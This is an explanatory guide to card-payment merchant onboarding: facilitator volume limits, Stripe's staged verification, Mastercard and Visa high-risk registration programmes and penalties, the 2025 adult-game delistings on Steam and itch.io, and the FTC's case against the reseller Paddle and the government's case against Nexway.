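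A sponsored merchant depends on its facilitator's good standing. If Mastercard removes the facilitator from its register, the merchant's agreement ends automatically and immediately, even if the merchant has done nothing wrong. The merchant has some protection for money already on its way. The facilitator may use the settlement money it receives only to pay its merchants, and it still owes a merchant for a sale until the money reaches that merchant. (It may hold some back as a reserve.)

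### When a merchant needs a direct agreement

A sponsored merchant must also sign an agreement with the acquirer once its yearly volume passes a limit, which now differs greatly between Mastercard and Visa. The Mastercard column is from June 2026 and the Visa column from April 2024, so a merchant near Visa's limit should check for a newer figure.

| | Mastercard | Visa |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly volume on that network | More than $10 million | More than $1 million |
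| Time to sign | The rule gives no grace period | New merchants sign before their first sale; existing ones at renewal or within two years, whichever is earlier |
| Exempt lines of business | Utilities, landlords, hospitals, schools, taxes and a few others | Much the same, plus court costs, fines and bail |
| Other exemption | The acquirer supervises the facilitator more closely | The merchant has been with the same facilitator and acquirer for two years, and the acquirer gets regular reports |

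A shop that takes $3 million a year on each network would therefore need a direct agreement under Visa's rule but not under Mastercard's. Visa would still let the facilitator provide its services to the shop, including settlement.

The limits used to be much lower. Around 2014 Mastercard raised its limit from $100,000 to $1 million, according to Digital Transactions, while Visa's stayed at $100,000. By 2020 Visa's limit was $1 million in the US, Canada, Europe and four Asia-Pacific markets, and $100,000 elsewhere. Visa added its exemptions in October 2021. RPY's *Visa Card Brand Rules Update to Payment Facilitation* reports that Visa called that year's changes its biggest overhaul of facilitator policy in ten years.

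Visa's two-year exemption weakens its limit considerably. A merchant that passes $1 million in its first year has up to two more years to sign with the acquirer, and by then it will have been with its facilitator for at least two years. It may therefore never need to sign, provided its agreement doesn't come up for renewal first and the merchant, facilitator and acquirer all have clean recent records in Visa's risk programmes. The rule mainly affects merchants that are already large when they join a facilitator.

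Mastercard's tenfold higher limit also lets much larger exposures build up before the acquirer has to deal with the merchant. A merchant that delivers 30 days after each sale has about $82,000 of undelivered orders if it sells $1 million a year, and about $820,000 if it sells $10 million.

An acquirer can let a merchant outside the exempt lines of business exceed $10 million without a direct agreement only if the acquirer has read-only access to the facilitator's systems and reviews at least 5 percent of the facilitator's new merchants every month. The facilitator must also use software that monitors its online merchants for illegal sales, and Mastercard must have reviewed how the acquirer uses facilitators.

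A 5 percent sample is better at finding organised fraud than single bad merchants. If the acquirer picks at random, it has a 5 percent chance of reviewing any one merchant, but an 87 percent chance (1 − 0.95⁴⁰) of reviewing at least one account from a scheme that opened 40, as Apex did. The reviewer would then have the harder task of recognising a nominee whose documents are genuine.

### Stripe's staged requirements

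Stripe checks merchants in stages. According to its instructions for platforms, such as marketplaces whose sellers take payments through Stripe, it labels each piece of information by when it needs it. "Currently due" information must be provided now, and "eventually due" information includes what Stripe expects to need later.

The platform can ask merchants for all the information at the start or only for what is currently due. Stripe says that asking for everything at the start usually takes a single request, avoids missed deadlines, and exposes risk early when a merchant refuses to provide something. The only advantage it lists for asking in stages is that merchants can start quickly.

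The stages below are typical for a US company.

| Stage | What Stripe needs | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first charge | Basic details of the business and its representative, and often its owners' names | The merchant cannot take cards |
| Before the first payout | A bank account, and anything else the country requires for payouts | The money stays with Stripe |
| At later thresholds | For example, a verified tax number at $600 or 30 days, and part of each owner's Social Security number at $500,000 | Stripe pauses charges or payouts |
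| When the rules change | Whatever the new rules add | Stripe restricts the account after its due date |

The 2026 changes in Europe are an example of the last stage. Stripe announced the new requirements in advance, then marked them "currently due" for existing merchants between June and August, before each account's deadline.

After a failed check, an applicant may have to re-enter only some details. If a European representative's name and date of birth match but the address doesn't, Stripe accepts the date of birth and asks again for the name and address. An applicant who mistyped a street name can now correct it, whereas Stripe previously asked for a document straight away.

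If Stripe pauses only a merchant's payouts, customers can still buy, and Stripe holds the money, which can cover refunds. Pausing charges keeps any more customers from losing money but also stops the merchant's sales.

### A new seller's first two months

Suppose a new US shop sells garden furniture through a platform and promises delivery in four weeks. It sells $500 of furniture in its first 30 days, then starts advertising and sells $1,000 a day. Stripe pays out each day's sales two days later. Stripe does apply the 30-day check on the tax number to such merchants, but the other terms are invented: Stripe asks for an identity document once the shop has taken $10,000, allows 14 days, and pauses charges a week after it pauses payouts. The table ignores fees.

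| Day | Event | Taken from customers | Paid to the shop | Held by Stripe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The typed details match, and the shop makes a $50 sale | $50 | $0 | $50 |
| 30 | The tax number matches | $500 | $500 | $0 |
| 40 | Sales pass $10,000, and Stripe asks for a document | $10,500 | $8,500 | $2,000 |
| 52 | The shop uploads a cropped photo, which Stripe rejects | $22,500 | $20,500 | $2,000 |
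| 54 | The deadline passes, and Stripe pauses payouts | $24,500 | $22,500 | $2,000 |
| 61 | Stripe pauses charges | $31,500 | $22,500 | $9,000 |

If the owner is honest and sends the whole photo on day 62, the shop gets its $9,000. But it has gone more than a week without income, probably just when it needed to pay its supplier.

Now suppose the shop is a fraud that delivered the first month's orders to look genuine and nothing after that. By day 54, customers have paid $24,000 for furniture that will never come, and Stripe holds $2,000. Once the customers dispute the sales, Stripe is short $22,000. By day 61, customers have paid another $7,000. Stripe has paused payouts and kept all of it, so the shortfall hasn't grown, but the customers who ordered that week still have to get their money back.

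Most of the loss comes from the 14-day deadline. If Stripe had stopped payouts on day 40 and waited for the document, it would have been short only $8,000. Stripe would not have learned of the problem from disputes in time, because the first undelivered order wasn't due until day 59.

### Whether early approval is worth the risk

Instant approval is most valuable to sellers who stay small. Someone who sells $2,000 of pottery at a weekend fair can't wait a week for an underwriter, and the processor risks little by approving her. She won't have to provide extra documents unless her sales reach the threshold that requires them.

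Deferring the checks can hurt even an honest seller if its sales grow. The furniture shop was taking about $17 a day in its first month, so a five-day wait at the start would have cost it about $83 in sales. Because the checks came when it was busy, it instead had $9,000 it couldn't use.

The processor has to compare its losses from fraud with the income it would lose by driving away honest merchants. Suppose 10,000 merchants apply in a year, and asking all of them for a document at the start would make 5 percent of the honest ones give up. If each would have sold $20,000 a year and the processor keeps 1 percent, it loses about 500 × $200, or $100,000 a year. If the document check stops half the frauds, and each would have cost the processor $22,000, it saves an average of $11,000 per fraudulent applicant. The check breaks even at about nine fraudulent applicants among the 10,000.

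These figures are made up, but they show why processors can reasonably disagree. A processor with few fraudulent applicants, or with impatient honest ones, does better by postponing its checks until after approval. The calculation also leaves out harm to other people, including honest sellers who gave up and customers who had to dispute a charge.

A better compromise in many cases is to approve charges immediately but hold the first payout until the document passes. The furniture shop could then have started selling on day 1, and a fraudster with no acceptable document would have received nothing. An honest seller would still have to wait for its money, which is hard if it needs the first sale to buy materials for the second. Holding the payout also wouldn't stop nominees, who would pass the check and get paid.

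Another weakness of fixed thresholds is that a fraudster can stay below them. Someone with ten accounts could take $9,000 through each, $90,000 in total, without reaching the $10,000 document check. The processor would have to notice that the same person controls all ten.

Outsiders can't easily judge how well staged checks work. Stripe's guide doesn't give the number of merchants who miss a deadline, how many of those are honest, or how much they had received by then. Stripe can evidently estimate some of this, since in its timetable for the European changes it promised each platform an estimated count of its affected accounts in March 2026. If Stripe also published how many accounts it later restricted and how many of those it reinstated, outsiders could see how often the deadlines catch fraud and how often they only stop honest merchants over problems such as a bad photo.

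## Registering and pricing high-risk merchants

Some lines of business have trouble finding a processor even when they deliver at once and have plenty of cash. Networks and processors call them high-risk, for one or more of three reasons:

- **Disputes.** Customers often dispute the sales, as they do with free trials that turn into subscriptions.
- **Legality.** A sale may be lawful in one place and a crime in another, as with online gambling.
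- **Reputation.** The sale is lawful, but the network or its banks don't want to be associated with it. Adult content is the usual example.

Each reason for treating a merchant as high-risk needs a different remedy. A reserve can cover losses from disputes, but it doesn't make an unlicensed casino legal, and a licence won't reassure a bank worried about its reputation. The card networks' lists of high-risk categories mostly cover businesses that raise legal concerns. They omit airlines, even though an airline can leave an acquirer with enormous losses.

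### Mastercard's registration programme

Mastercard's Specialty Merchant Registration Program requires acquirers to register certain merchants before processing their sales. The table lists the categories in the February 2025 edition of Mastercard's security rules. The reasons in the middle column are interpretations, since Mastercard doesn't give one for each category.

| Category | Main concern | Examples of extra requirements |
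|---|---|---|
| Online adult content | Reputation and illegal content | The merchant verifies uploaders and reviews uploads before publication |
| Online gambling | Legality | A licence for each jurisdiction |
| Government lotteries | Legality | In the US, a legal opinion |
| Games of skill, including fantasy sports | Legality | A licence, and independent certification of the merchant's controls |
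| Online pharmacies and tobacco sellers | Legality | A yearly check that the business is still lawful |
| High-risk file-sharing sites | Piracy | The same yearly check |
| Recreational cannabis (Canada only) | Legality | A provincial licence |
| High-risk trading, such as binary options | Legality and disputes | A legal opinion from a law firm in each country |
| Cryptocurrency | Legality | Any licences, and a yearly check |
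| Subscriptions for physical goods | Disputes | Registration of companies that can see card data |

For every category, the acquirer files the merchant's name, address and web addresses, and describes what the merchant sells and how it handles payments, refunds and card data. The acquirer also files each principal owner's name, address, tax or national identity number, and previous business relationships. This is stricter than Mastercard's ordinary screening, which lets the acquirer decide what it needs to know about owners.

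An officer of the acquirer must certify that the acquirer has investigated diligently and believes the information is true. By registering the merchant, the acquirer also affirms that the business operates only where the acquirer has confirmed it is legal, and that the business has controls to prevent it from operating elsewhere. A nominee could still pass these checks, since she would have a genuine tax number and probably no earlier businesses to report.

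Mastercard can charge an acquirer up to $10,000 for failing to register a merchant. If the merchant is still unregistered ten days after a notice, Mastercard adds $5,000 a month for up to three months and $25,000 a month after that. Failing to register the merchant for a year would cost the acquirer up to $250,000.

### The 2026 fees

Mastercard used to charge the acquirer $500 a year for each registered merchant. Its *New and Updated Specialty Merchant Registration Program Fees* (2025) raised this to $1,000 from May 2026 in the US and several other regions. It also introduced a $50,000 annual licence fee for the acquirer and a charge of 2 cents plus 0.1 percent on each sale.

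Mastercard doesn't let an acquirer keep high-risk merchants without a licence. The licence costs $50,000 whether the acquirer has five such merchants or 500, which works out to $10,000 or $100 per merchant. An acquirer with only a few therefore has good reason to drop them.

The charges on sales start on different dates depending on the region and merchant category. Mastercard's bulletin gave 3 June 2026 for all categories. But TabaPay's *New Mastercard Specialty Merchant Fees*, a processor's notice to its merchants, gives that date only for US cryptocurrency and high-risk securities. It lists 24 July for other US categories and 24 September for Canada. PayPal's *April 2026 Release Guide* gives 1 October for Europe, where pharmacies are among the exemptions, and 2029 for Japan.

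Mastercard has also revised the programme's standards since the 2025 edition, so an acquirer should check the current manual before filing.

### Two examples

Suppose a cryptocurrency exchange wants to sell bitcoin to cardholders in three countries. Under the 2025 rules, its acquirer has to:

1. Get a copy of the exchange's licence, if there is one, for each country, and proof of registration with a licensed trading platform where the law requires it.
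2. Verify that the business complies with every law that applies to the exchange, the acquirer, the issuers, Mastercard and any prospective customer.
3. Register the exchange.
4. Mark each sale with category code 6051 and an identifier for cryptocurrency.
5. Confirm at least every 12 months, and whenever the law changes, that the business is still lawful.

A lawyer's opinion or accreditation by a recognised body can support the second step, but Mastercard doesn't require either. In a country that doesn't license exchanges, the opinion may be the only real evidence. The acquirer warrants that it has done the verification, so it can't simply blame the exchange if the check was poor.

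If the exchange makes 5,000 Mastercard sales of $200 each month, the new charges come to 5,000 × ($0.02 + $0.20), or $1,100. According to TabaPay, the charges don't apply when a customer loads a balance by card and buys from it later. The exchange could save about $13,000 a year by having its customers pay this way.

If a company sells a $5 sample of vitamins and then charges $40 a month until the customer cancels, the acquirer files the same general information and uses code 5968. The acquirer must verify that the business is lawful when it registers the company, but the 2025 section on subscriptions doesn't require it to repeat that check every year. The category also covers magazines and newspapers but not software, even though a software trial can be just as hard to cancel.

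All registered merchants must monitor for repeated or simultaneous attempts on the same card number. This is useful against people testing stolen cards, but it wouldn't reveal that the vitamin company had hidden its cancellation page.

The fees wouldn't stop a dishonest seller either. At 2026 prices, registering Apex's 40 accounts would have cost $40,000 a year, which Apex could have recovered with 445 of its $90 charges. The filing might have done more to stop Apex, because an officer of the acquirer would have had to vouch for each nominee.

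### Visa's Integrity Risk Program

Visa describes its equivalent as a framework to deter, detect and remediate illegal activity. The acquirer must register itself for this kind of business before it registers any merchants. Visa sorts the categories into three tiers, as listed by G2 Risk Solutions' *Visa Replaces Global Brand Protection Program* and the trade magazine The Green Sheet:

- **Tier 1:** adult content, dating and escort services, and gambling
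- **Tier 2:** cryptocurrency, file-sharing sites and games of skill
- **Tier 3:** high-risk financial trading, outbound telemarketing, subscriptions that continue until cancelled, and tobacco

G2 puts pharmacies in tier 1, while The Green Sheet puts them in tier 2. Dating and telemarketing aren't on Mastercard's list.

Visa charges $950 for each merchant at registration and again every year, The Green Sheet reported in 2023. Helcim's *Fees for high-risk merchants*, a processor's help page, also gives $950, but G2 Risk Solutions' *Visa Integrity Risk Program* puts the initial fee at $900. Segpay, a processor that specialises in adult content, says a merchant owes the fee separately for each acquirer or facilitator it uses. Keeping a spare processor is therefore expensive. Three acquirers would cost an adult site $2,850 a year in Visa fees and, since Mastercard also bills each acquirer, another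 $3,000 in Mastercard fees.

Visa also charges an Integrity Risk Fee on some sales. It introduced the fee in Europe in April 2024 and, according to the industry blog Cardtraq, has applied it to certain cryptocurrency sales since April 2026.

According to Helcim, a tobacco shop can usually key in up to 50 percent of its Mastercard sales before it needs to register, but only 0.01 percent of its Visa sales, which is $5 on monthly Visa sales of $50,000. Visa may waive its fee for a pharmacy with certain certifications, but Mastercard does not.

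### Penalties for illegal or brand-damaging sales

Registration doesn't protect an acquirer if the merchant then sells something it shouldn't. Mastercard investigates such sales under its Business Risk Assessment and Mitigation (BRAM) program, after referrals from police, copyright holders, industry groups, cardholders and others. The program mainly enforces two rules, including rule 5.12.7. These rules forbid acquirers to facilitate anything illegal, or anything, including a lawful sale, that "in the opinion of the Corporation" may damage Mastercard's reputation.

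The acquirer usually has five business days to respond, or two if the case came from a government body. It must send Mastercard the merchant's application and signed agreement, its monthly sales, the result of any MATCH query, and a plan to fix the problem.

The penalty can be $200,000 for each merchant. If the acquirer shows by clear and convincing evidence that the sales began less than 80 days before the notice, it may pay $2,500 a day instead. For sales that began 20 days before the notice, the penalty would be $50,000, so records of when a merchant started selling something could save the acquirer $150,000.

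Mastercard may also reduce the penalty. The 2025 rules offered larger reductions to acquirers that hired an approved company to monitor their merchants' websites, including members-only areas. The table applies the full reductions to a $200,000 penalty.

| What happened | With approved monitoring | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| The acquirer or its monitoring company found the sales and stopped them before Mastercard noticed | $0 | $0 |
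| Mastercard found them, and they stopped within two business days | $50,000 | $150,000 |
| Mastercard found them, and they continued for longer | $200,000 | $200,000 |

Joining the monitoring programme was voluntary under those rules. A website scan has been compulsory for new merchants since 1 January 2026, according to *Navigating Changes to Mastercard’s Merchant Monitoring Program (MMP)* (2025) by LegitScript, which sells such monitoring.

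### Specialist acquirers

These penalties help explain why ordinary acquirers refuse whole categories. If an acquirer keeps 1 percent of an adult site's $100,000 monthly sales, it earns $12,000 a year, and a single $200,000 penalty would take almost 17 years to earn back. A specialist that keeps 5 percent would need a little over three years. If the specialist expects a 5 percent chance of such a penalty each year, it has to charge about 0.8 percent of sales just to cover that risk. (These rates are invented.)

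A specialist can also spread the licence fee and the cost of compliance staff over many similar merchants. It knows the trade well enough to tell a properly run site from a dangerous one. It can charge its merchants more because they have few alternatives. Specialists are still selective. CCBill, which serves high-risk merchants, warns in *Visa Integrity Risk Program (VIRP)* that it doesn't support every business model on Visa's list.

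Little good public evidence exists on specialists' terms, and much of it comes from companies looking for customers. Durango Merchant Services, one such company, says rolling reserves, volume caps and higher rates are common until a merchant has a track record. Icetree (2026) puts the standard reserve at 10 percent of sales, held for 180 days. It adds that acquirers now often take 5 to 15 percent of a month's expected sales upfront and hold back less later. The adult site would have to put up $5,000 to $15,000 before its first sale.

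Even a full 10 percent reserve would level off at $60,000. If the specialist had to pay a $200,000 penalty and the site couldn't reimburse it, the specialist would still be $140,000 short. A larger reserve might leave the site without enough cash to operate. A specialist therefore has a stronger reason than most processors to want a personal guarantee from an owner it can find.

### Adult games on Steam and itch.io

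In July 2025 two large online game stores restricted adult games under pressure from payment companies. Collective Shout, an Australian group that campaigns against the sexualisation of girls and the objectification of women, had complained about the stores to their payment processors. The campaign came after the game *No Mercy* appeared, which itch.io, one of the two stores, had banned in April.

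404 Media's *Steam Bends to Payment Processors on Porn Games* reports that Valve, which runs Steam, changed its rules on 15 July to ban "certain kinds of adult content" and to require developers to comply with the standards of payment processors and financial institutions. On 23 July, itch.io hid all its adult games from search and browsing, including lawful ones that nobody had complained about.

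itch.io's *Update on NSFW content* (2025) explains why the company went further than Steam. Valve approves every game before it goes on sale on Steam, so it could pick out particular ones. Anyone can publish on itch.io, which had more than 2 million pages and couldn't rely on creators to label them correctly. It was also too small to push back much, and losing PayPal would have stopped it from paying many creators.

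The parties gave different accounts of who was responsible:

| Party | Its account |
|---|---|
| Collective Shout | It claimed credit for the removals on Steam, according to Rascal's *Itch.io delists games under pressure from payment processors* |
| itch.io | Its processors were scrutinising its content, and it was waiting for final decisions from Stripe and PayPal |
| Stripe | Its banking partners didn't allow sexually explicit content, although the card networks generally did, according to a message that itch.io passed on |
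| Mastercard | It had not evaluated any game or required any restrictions, and it allowed all lawful purchases |
| Valve | Processors rejected its policy of selling legal games and cited Mastercard's rule 5.12.7 |

Mastercard gave its account in *Clarifying recent headlines on gaming content* (2025). Valve replied the same day, telling GamingOnLinux that Mastercard had communicated with the processors and their banks but not with Valve, despite Valve's request (*Mastercard release a statement about game stores, payment processors and adult content*, 2025).

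These accounts are mostly compatible. An acquirer could worry about a $200,000 penalty even if Mastercard named no game, and an acquirer that can't predict how Mastercard will judge a sale has reason to refuse anything doubtful. But Mastercard's claim to allow all lawful purchases is hard to reconcile with its rules, which ban brand-damaging sales. Its 2025 standards also forbid adult sites from marketing content in a way that suggests it depicts nonconsensual activity, with no exception for lawful fiction.

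Gaming Amigos reported that Stripe also acknowledged that the networks allow adult content if the merchant has the right registrations. Steam could probably meet Mastercard's requirement to review uploads before publication, since it already approves every game. Itch.io would have to give up open publishing to meet it, at least for adult games.

On 31 July itch.io began listing free adult games again and said paid ones would return slowly. It stopped taking Stripe payments for adult content and looked for processors more willing to handle it. Stripe told itch.io that it could not support "content designed for sexual gratification", according to Stevivor's *itch.io reindexes free NSFW games as Stripe doubles down on moderation*.

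Stripe now acquires some US sales under its own Georgia charter, so for those sales it can no longer cite a sponsoring bank's objections as its reason for refusing adult content. It could still refuse such content to avoid network penalties. In March 2026 the FTC's chairman wrote to PayPal, Stripe, Visa and Mastercard about reports that financial companies had denied customers service, but he was concerned about denials based on customers' political or religious views.

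## Selling through a merchant of record

A software company can take cards without a merchant account if it sells through a merchant of record, which resells the product in its own name. Paddle, FastSpring and Lemon Squeezy built their businesses as merchants of record. Stripe bought Lemon Squeezy in 2024 and announced its own merchant-of-record service, Managed Payments, in April 2025, according to Checkout Page's *What are Stripe Managed Payments*. Stripe released the service as a public preview in February 2026 (Stripe, 2026).

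Suppliers use a merchant of record mainly because it takes over most of their sales tax work. A company that sells an app worldwide may owe sales tax or VAT in dozens of countries. Stripe's service handles these taxes in more than 80 countries.

### One sale through a reseller

Suppose Nadia's company sells a photo editor for $100 through a reseller, and a UK customer buys it, paying an extra $20 in VAT. The reseller buys the program from Nadia's company and sells it to the customer at the same moment. Paddle, one such reseller, owns the product only for that moment under its contracts, according to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, and Other Relief* (2025).

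The acquirer pays the reseller, which sends the VAT to the tax authority and pays Nadia's company later (once a month, in Paddle's case). With invented fees, the money divides like this:

| | Dollars |
|---|---|
| The customer pays | 120.00 |
| Card fees | −3.60 |
| VAT | −20.00 |
| Payment to Nadia's company | −94.00 |
| The reseller keeps | 2.40 |

The customer's card statement shows the reseller's name, sometimes followed by the product's. If the customer disputes the sale after Nadia's company has taken its $94 and disappeared, the reseller has to repay the $120 and loses $97.60, assuming it can reclaim the VAT. The reseller is in roughly the same position as the acquirer in the lamp example, so it has the same financial reasons to examine its suppliers.

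### What a supplier has to provide

A supplier using Stripe's service still needs a Stripe account and must identify its business, representative and owners as usual. According to Stripe's *Managed Payments eligibility*, Stripe also reviews the supplier's type of business and location. The supplier must be in one of 38 supported places, hold the rights to its product and sell it directly, not through a marketplace.

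The product must be digital and fully automated. Software, games, e-books and online courses qualify, but live coaching and tech support don't, because they involve human work. Antivirus programs also qualify. The sellers in the Paddle case sold programs of that kind first and tech support afterwards.

Paddle asked for much less, at least in the years the FTC investigated. According to the FTC, a supplier filled in a short form with its company name, a contact, its website, a product description and its expected monthly revenue. Paddle might then ask for an identity document, such as a passport, and details such as the owner's date of birth and nationality. It sometimes asked for company registration papers or looked briefly at the website, but often only after opening the account. A supplier could start selling once it had agreed to the fee and given a bank account for payouts, and some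 started before they had finished the identity check.

A court order has since set a minimum for Paddle. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, and Other Relief* (2025) requires Paddle to collect these facts before it accepts a supplier:

- the company's names, industry, legal form and age, and whether sanctions apply to it
- the names of the people who control it and of anyone with a majority stake
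- its websites, its locations and what its product does
- any account that a bank or processor closed or suspended over fraud or other unlawful conduct in the past ten years
- any government action against it for fraud or deception in the same period

Paddle must also take reasonable steps to check the answers. The order is stricter about a supplier's past than about its ownership. If three people each own a third of a company, none has a majority, so Paddle only has to name whoever controls it. The order doesn't specifically require an identity document or a selfie.

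### Compared with a direct merchant

The networks' screening rules apply to the merchant, which in these sales is the reseller. The table shows how this affects the supplier.

| Check | Merchant with its own account | Supplier selling through a reseller |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and owners | The acquirer or facilitator checks them under network rules | Moves to the reseller, which sets most of its own standards |
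| Website and product | The acquirer or facilitator reviews them | Moves to the reseller |
| MATCH query | Compulsory | Disappears, since the acquirer queries the reseller |
| Dispute ratio | The network sees the merchant's own ratio | Disappears into the reseller's combined ratio |
| Sanctions | Apply | Remain |
| Payout account | A bank has identified the holder | Remains |

When a reseller is separate from its acquirer, the acquirer can know very little about the reseller's suppliers. Stripe loses much less of this information. *How Managed Payments works* says Stripe's own acquiring companies process the sales, so the same corporate group processes each sale and holds the supplier's file. Stripe also handles disputes, but charges the supplier a fee for each one.

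Under the order, each applicant must tell Paddle if it knows it has been on the MATCH list in the past five years. This is a weak substitute for the missing MATCH query, because a supplier that has been on the list can deny it.

### Reseller, facilitator or forbidden aggregator

A company that only collects payments for other sellers is a payment facilitator, even if its contracts use another term. If it hasn't registered as one, it is processing other companies' sales through an account that the acquirer approved for its own sales, and the card networks forbid this.

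The FTC argued that Paddle was on the wrong side of this line. The table compares the FTC's allegations with what one would expect of an ordinary reseller.

| | Ordinary reseller | Paddle, according to the FTC |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing | Advertises the product to customers | Advertised payment services to suppliers |
| Price and refund terms | Sets its own | Left them to the supplier |
| Delivery and support | Provides them or arranges them | Sent customers to the supplier, even for the activation key |
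| Ownership | Buys the product before selling it | Owned it for a moment |
| Revenue | Records the full price | Recorded only its fees |

When Visa and Wells Fargo, one of Paddle's acquirers, rejected Paddle's claim to be a reseller in 2020, they relied on who delivered the product and who supported it. These tests suit physical goods better than downloads. Software sellers don't need to keep stock, and many ordinary shops send customers to the manufacturer for technical help. The revenue figures are probably better evidence, since a company normally records the full price only if it controls the product before the sale.

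Registering as a facilitator wouldn't have solved Paddle's problem. Paddle held its accounts with facilitators such as Stripe and PayPal, and the card networks don't let one facilitator work through another. The FTC also says a facilitator may only sign merchants in the acquirer's own country, and several complaints from Paddle's US customers concerned overseas suppliers.

A company that calls itself the seller also risks being held responsible for deceptive sales. The FTC argued in the alternative that Paddle either unfairly processed payments for deceptive sellers or, if it was the seller as it claimed, was itself responsible for the deception. A consultant had warned Paddle in September 2020 that a true merchant of record bears all the risk and should know what it sells as well as any other merchant does.

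### FTC v. Paddle

The FTC sued Paddle in June 2025 over two groups of tech-support sellers. Paddle settled without admitting the allegations, so no court tested them.

PC Vark, an Indian company, allegedly used pop-ups that looked like warnings from Microsoft, Google or Apple to convince people that their computers had a virus. A free scan then "found" problems, and PC Vark sold the victim a program for $60 to $118 to fix them. To activate it, the victim had to call a number in India, where a telemarketer took control of the computer and sold hundreds of dollars of needless support. Paddle processed the first sale but not the second. PC Vark's sales through Paddle came to more than $11 million between April 2017 and January 2019. (The complaint also gives a figure of $12.5 million.)

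According to the FTC, Paddle's executives knew what was happening. In November 2017 a customer told Paddle that she had bought a $118.80 program and then spent over $700 more over the phone. Paddle refunded the program and told her to expect an investigation, but its monthly sales for PC Vark then grew. In 2018 its head of risk told the chief executive and finance chief that "dodgy phone selling" was causing most of PC Vark's disputes. That August, the antivirus company McAfee complained that accounts linked to PC Vark were impersonating it.

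PC Vark's dispute rate was above 1 percent, the networks' limit at the time, in 16 of the 17 months from September 2017. Paddle could tolerate this because it combined PC Vark's sales with its other suppliers' sales. If one supplier has 300 disputes on 10,000 sales (3 percent) and the others have 270 on 90,000 (0.3 percent), the combined rate is 570 on 100,000, or 0.57 percent, which is well under the limit. Paddle's chief executive told his board in July 2018 that the company "can absorb the higher chargeback rate" for this reason.

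Visa could briefly tell suppliers apart despite the mixing, because it tracked disputes by the name on the card statement, which differed by supplier. Paddle learned of this in November 2017 and changed the names so that Visa would see only Paddle. When Paddle finally dropped PC Vark, it didn't report the termination to the card networks, and it signed an agreement to earn a referral fee for sending the business to another processor.

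The second group, Reimage, sold "repair" software as Reimage and Restoro in much the same way. Paddle approached Reimage in February 2020. A Paddle risk employee found complaints about Reimage's false virus warnings, but Paddle approved the company anyway and offered it a discount. By June 2020 Paddle had processed over $500,000 for Reimage and was still asking it to finish an identity check that took five minutes. The FTC says a basic search would have revealed that the registered owners or directors were nominees. But the register would have shown only the nominees' names, so Paddle would also have had to notice that they weren't running the business.

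Adyen closed Paddle's account in 2020 after finding too many problem suppliers, and Paddle moved to other processors. Reimage kept growing, and by 2022 it was one of Paddle's five largest suppliers. The dispute rate on one of its accounts averaged over 3 percent in the first half of that year. Paddle kept the official dispute rate down with alerts that let it refund a customer before the bank's dispute reached the card network. The FTC sent Paddle a formal demand for information in September 2022, but Paddle kept processing Reimage's sales until at least June 2023. Those sales totaled more than $37 million.

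The FTC also charged Paddle over Reimage's subscriptions. Paddle's checkout page showed "Then $41.95/year" in small print without explaining that the plan would renew automatically. *FTC Targets “Merchant of Record” for Unlawful Payment Processing* (Berge, Bigart and Gordon, 2025) describes this use of the online subscription law against a merchant of record as novel, but it follows naturally from the merchant of record's control of the checkout.

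### Paddle's answer and the settlement

Paddle disagrees with the allegations. It says the case concerned two of the 6,000 companies it serves and that it never processed the phone sales. But it says it wishes it had dropped Restoro and Reimage sooner. It also says that customers' satisfaction scores were above 90 percent and that fewer than 0.0001 percent of these customers raised concerns about fraud.

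That last figure is hard to believe. At about $40 a sale, $37 million comes to roughly 925,000 sales. 0.0001 percent of that is less than one customer, but the FTC quotes several customers who complained of fraud or a scam.

Paddle agreed to pay $5 million, which the FTC (2025) said would go to Reimage's victims. The payment is about a tenth of the two groups' sales through Paddle, so it probably exceeded the fees Paddle earned from them, unless those fees were unusually high.

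The FTC's order permanently bans Paddle from serving companies that sell tech support by phone or through security pop-ups, and any company it has reason to know is on MATCH. For other suppliers, the main duties depend on risk:

- **High-risk suppliers**, including all remaining tech-support sellers, must provide six months of processing statements and a list of their recent processors. Paddle must test tech-support products on a clean computer to see whether they report false threats, and make test purchases every quarter.
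- **Suppliers with sales above $2 million a year** get regular reviews of their websites, complaints and transactions, and Paddle must calculate their dispute rates every month.
- **Suppliers with many disputes** get an investigation. This applies if a supplier has a rate above 0.9 percent and more than 75 disputes in any two of the past six months. Paddle must close its accounts within 90 days unless it can show in writing, by clear and convincing evidence, that the supplier's practices aren't deceptive or unfair.

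PC Vark must have had two months above the limit by the end of November 2017. If it also had more than 75 disputes in each of those months, the 90-day rule would have required Paddle to close PC Vark's accounts by about the end of February 2018. Paddle instead processed over $1 million a month for PC Vark from March to August. One weakness is that the 0.9 percent test appears to leave out disputes that Paddle prevents by issuing a refund, although the order forbids Paddle to use such refunds to lower an excessive rate without looking for the cause.

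Paddle must also send each facilitator a quarterly list of the suppliers whose sales it processes, with dispute figures for the risky ones, and make similar data available to acquirers and networks. This gives them much of the information they lack when a supplier has no account of its own. The order doesn't settle whether Paddle is a true reseller. Paddle says it can keep its business model without material changes.

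### The Nexway case

Nexway, a French software reseller, had faced similar allegations two years earlier. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Relief, Civil Penalties and Other Relief* (2023) alleged that Nexway processed over $18 million in charges through its accounts for Tech Live Connect, the operation behind PC Vark. Unlike Paddle, Nexway processed the phone sales, for a commission of 7 or 8 percent.

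Nexway looked more like a reseller than Paddle did, because its contracts gave it the right to set prices and made it responsible for returns. But its agreement with Adyen allowed it to take payment only for its own products, and the government accused it of credit card laundering, the older name for transaction laundering. Alternatively, the government argued, Nexway was the seller and had deceived the customers itself. The FTC brought no laundering charge against Paddle, perhaps because the telemarketing rule on laundering covers phone sales, which Paddle hadn't processed.

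The evidence that Nexway knew what its client was doing was even stronger than in Paddle's case. Adyen told Nexway to stop sending it Tech Live Connect's charges in February 2018, so Nexway sent them through another processor, Ingenico. That November, Nexway falsely told Ingenico that it had dropped the client. Nexway's own lawyer wrote in April 2019 that "for the moment we prefer to cash in and turn a blind eye". Tech-support clients brought in a quarter of the company's revenue. In July 2019, Nexway hired a professor to advise it on spotting fraudulent telemarketers. He suggested undercover calls, but Nexway adopted none of his recommendations. It dropped Tech Live Connect only in March 2020, after the FTC had demanded information.

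The judgment was for $16.5 million, but Nexway, its affiliate asknet and two executives paid only $650,000 between them because they couldn't afford the rest, according to the FTC. The agency later sent customers more than $610,000 in refunds.

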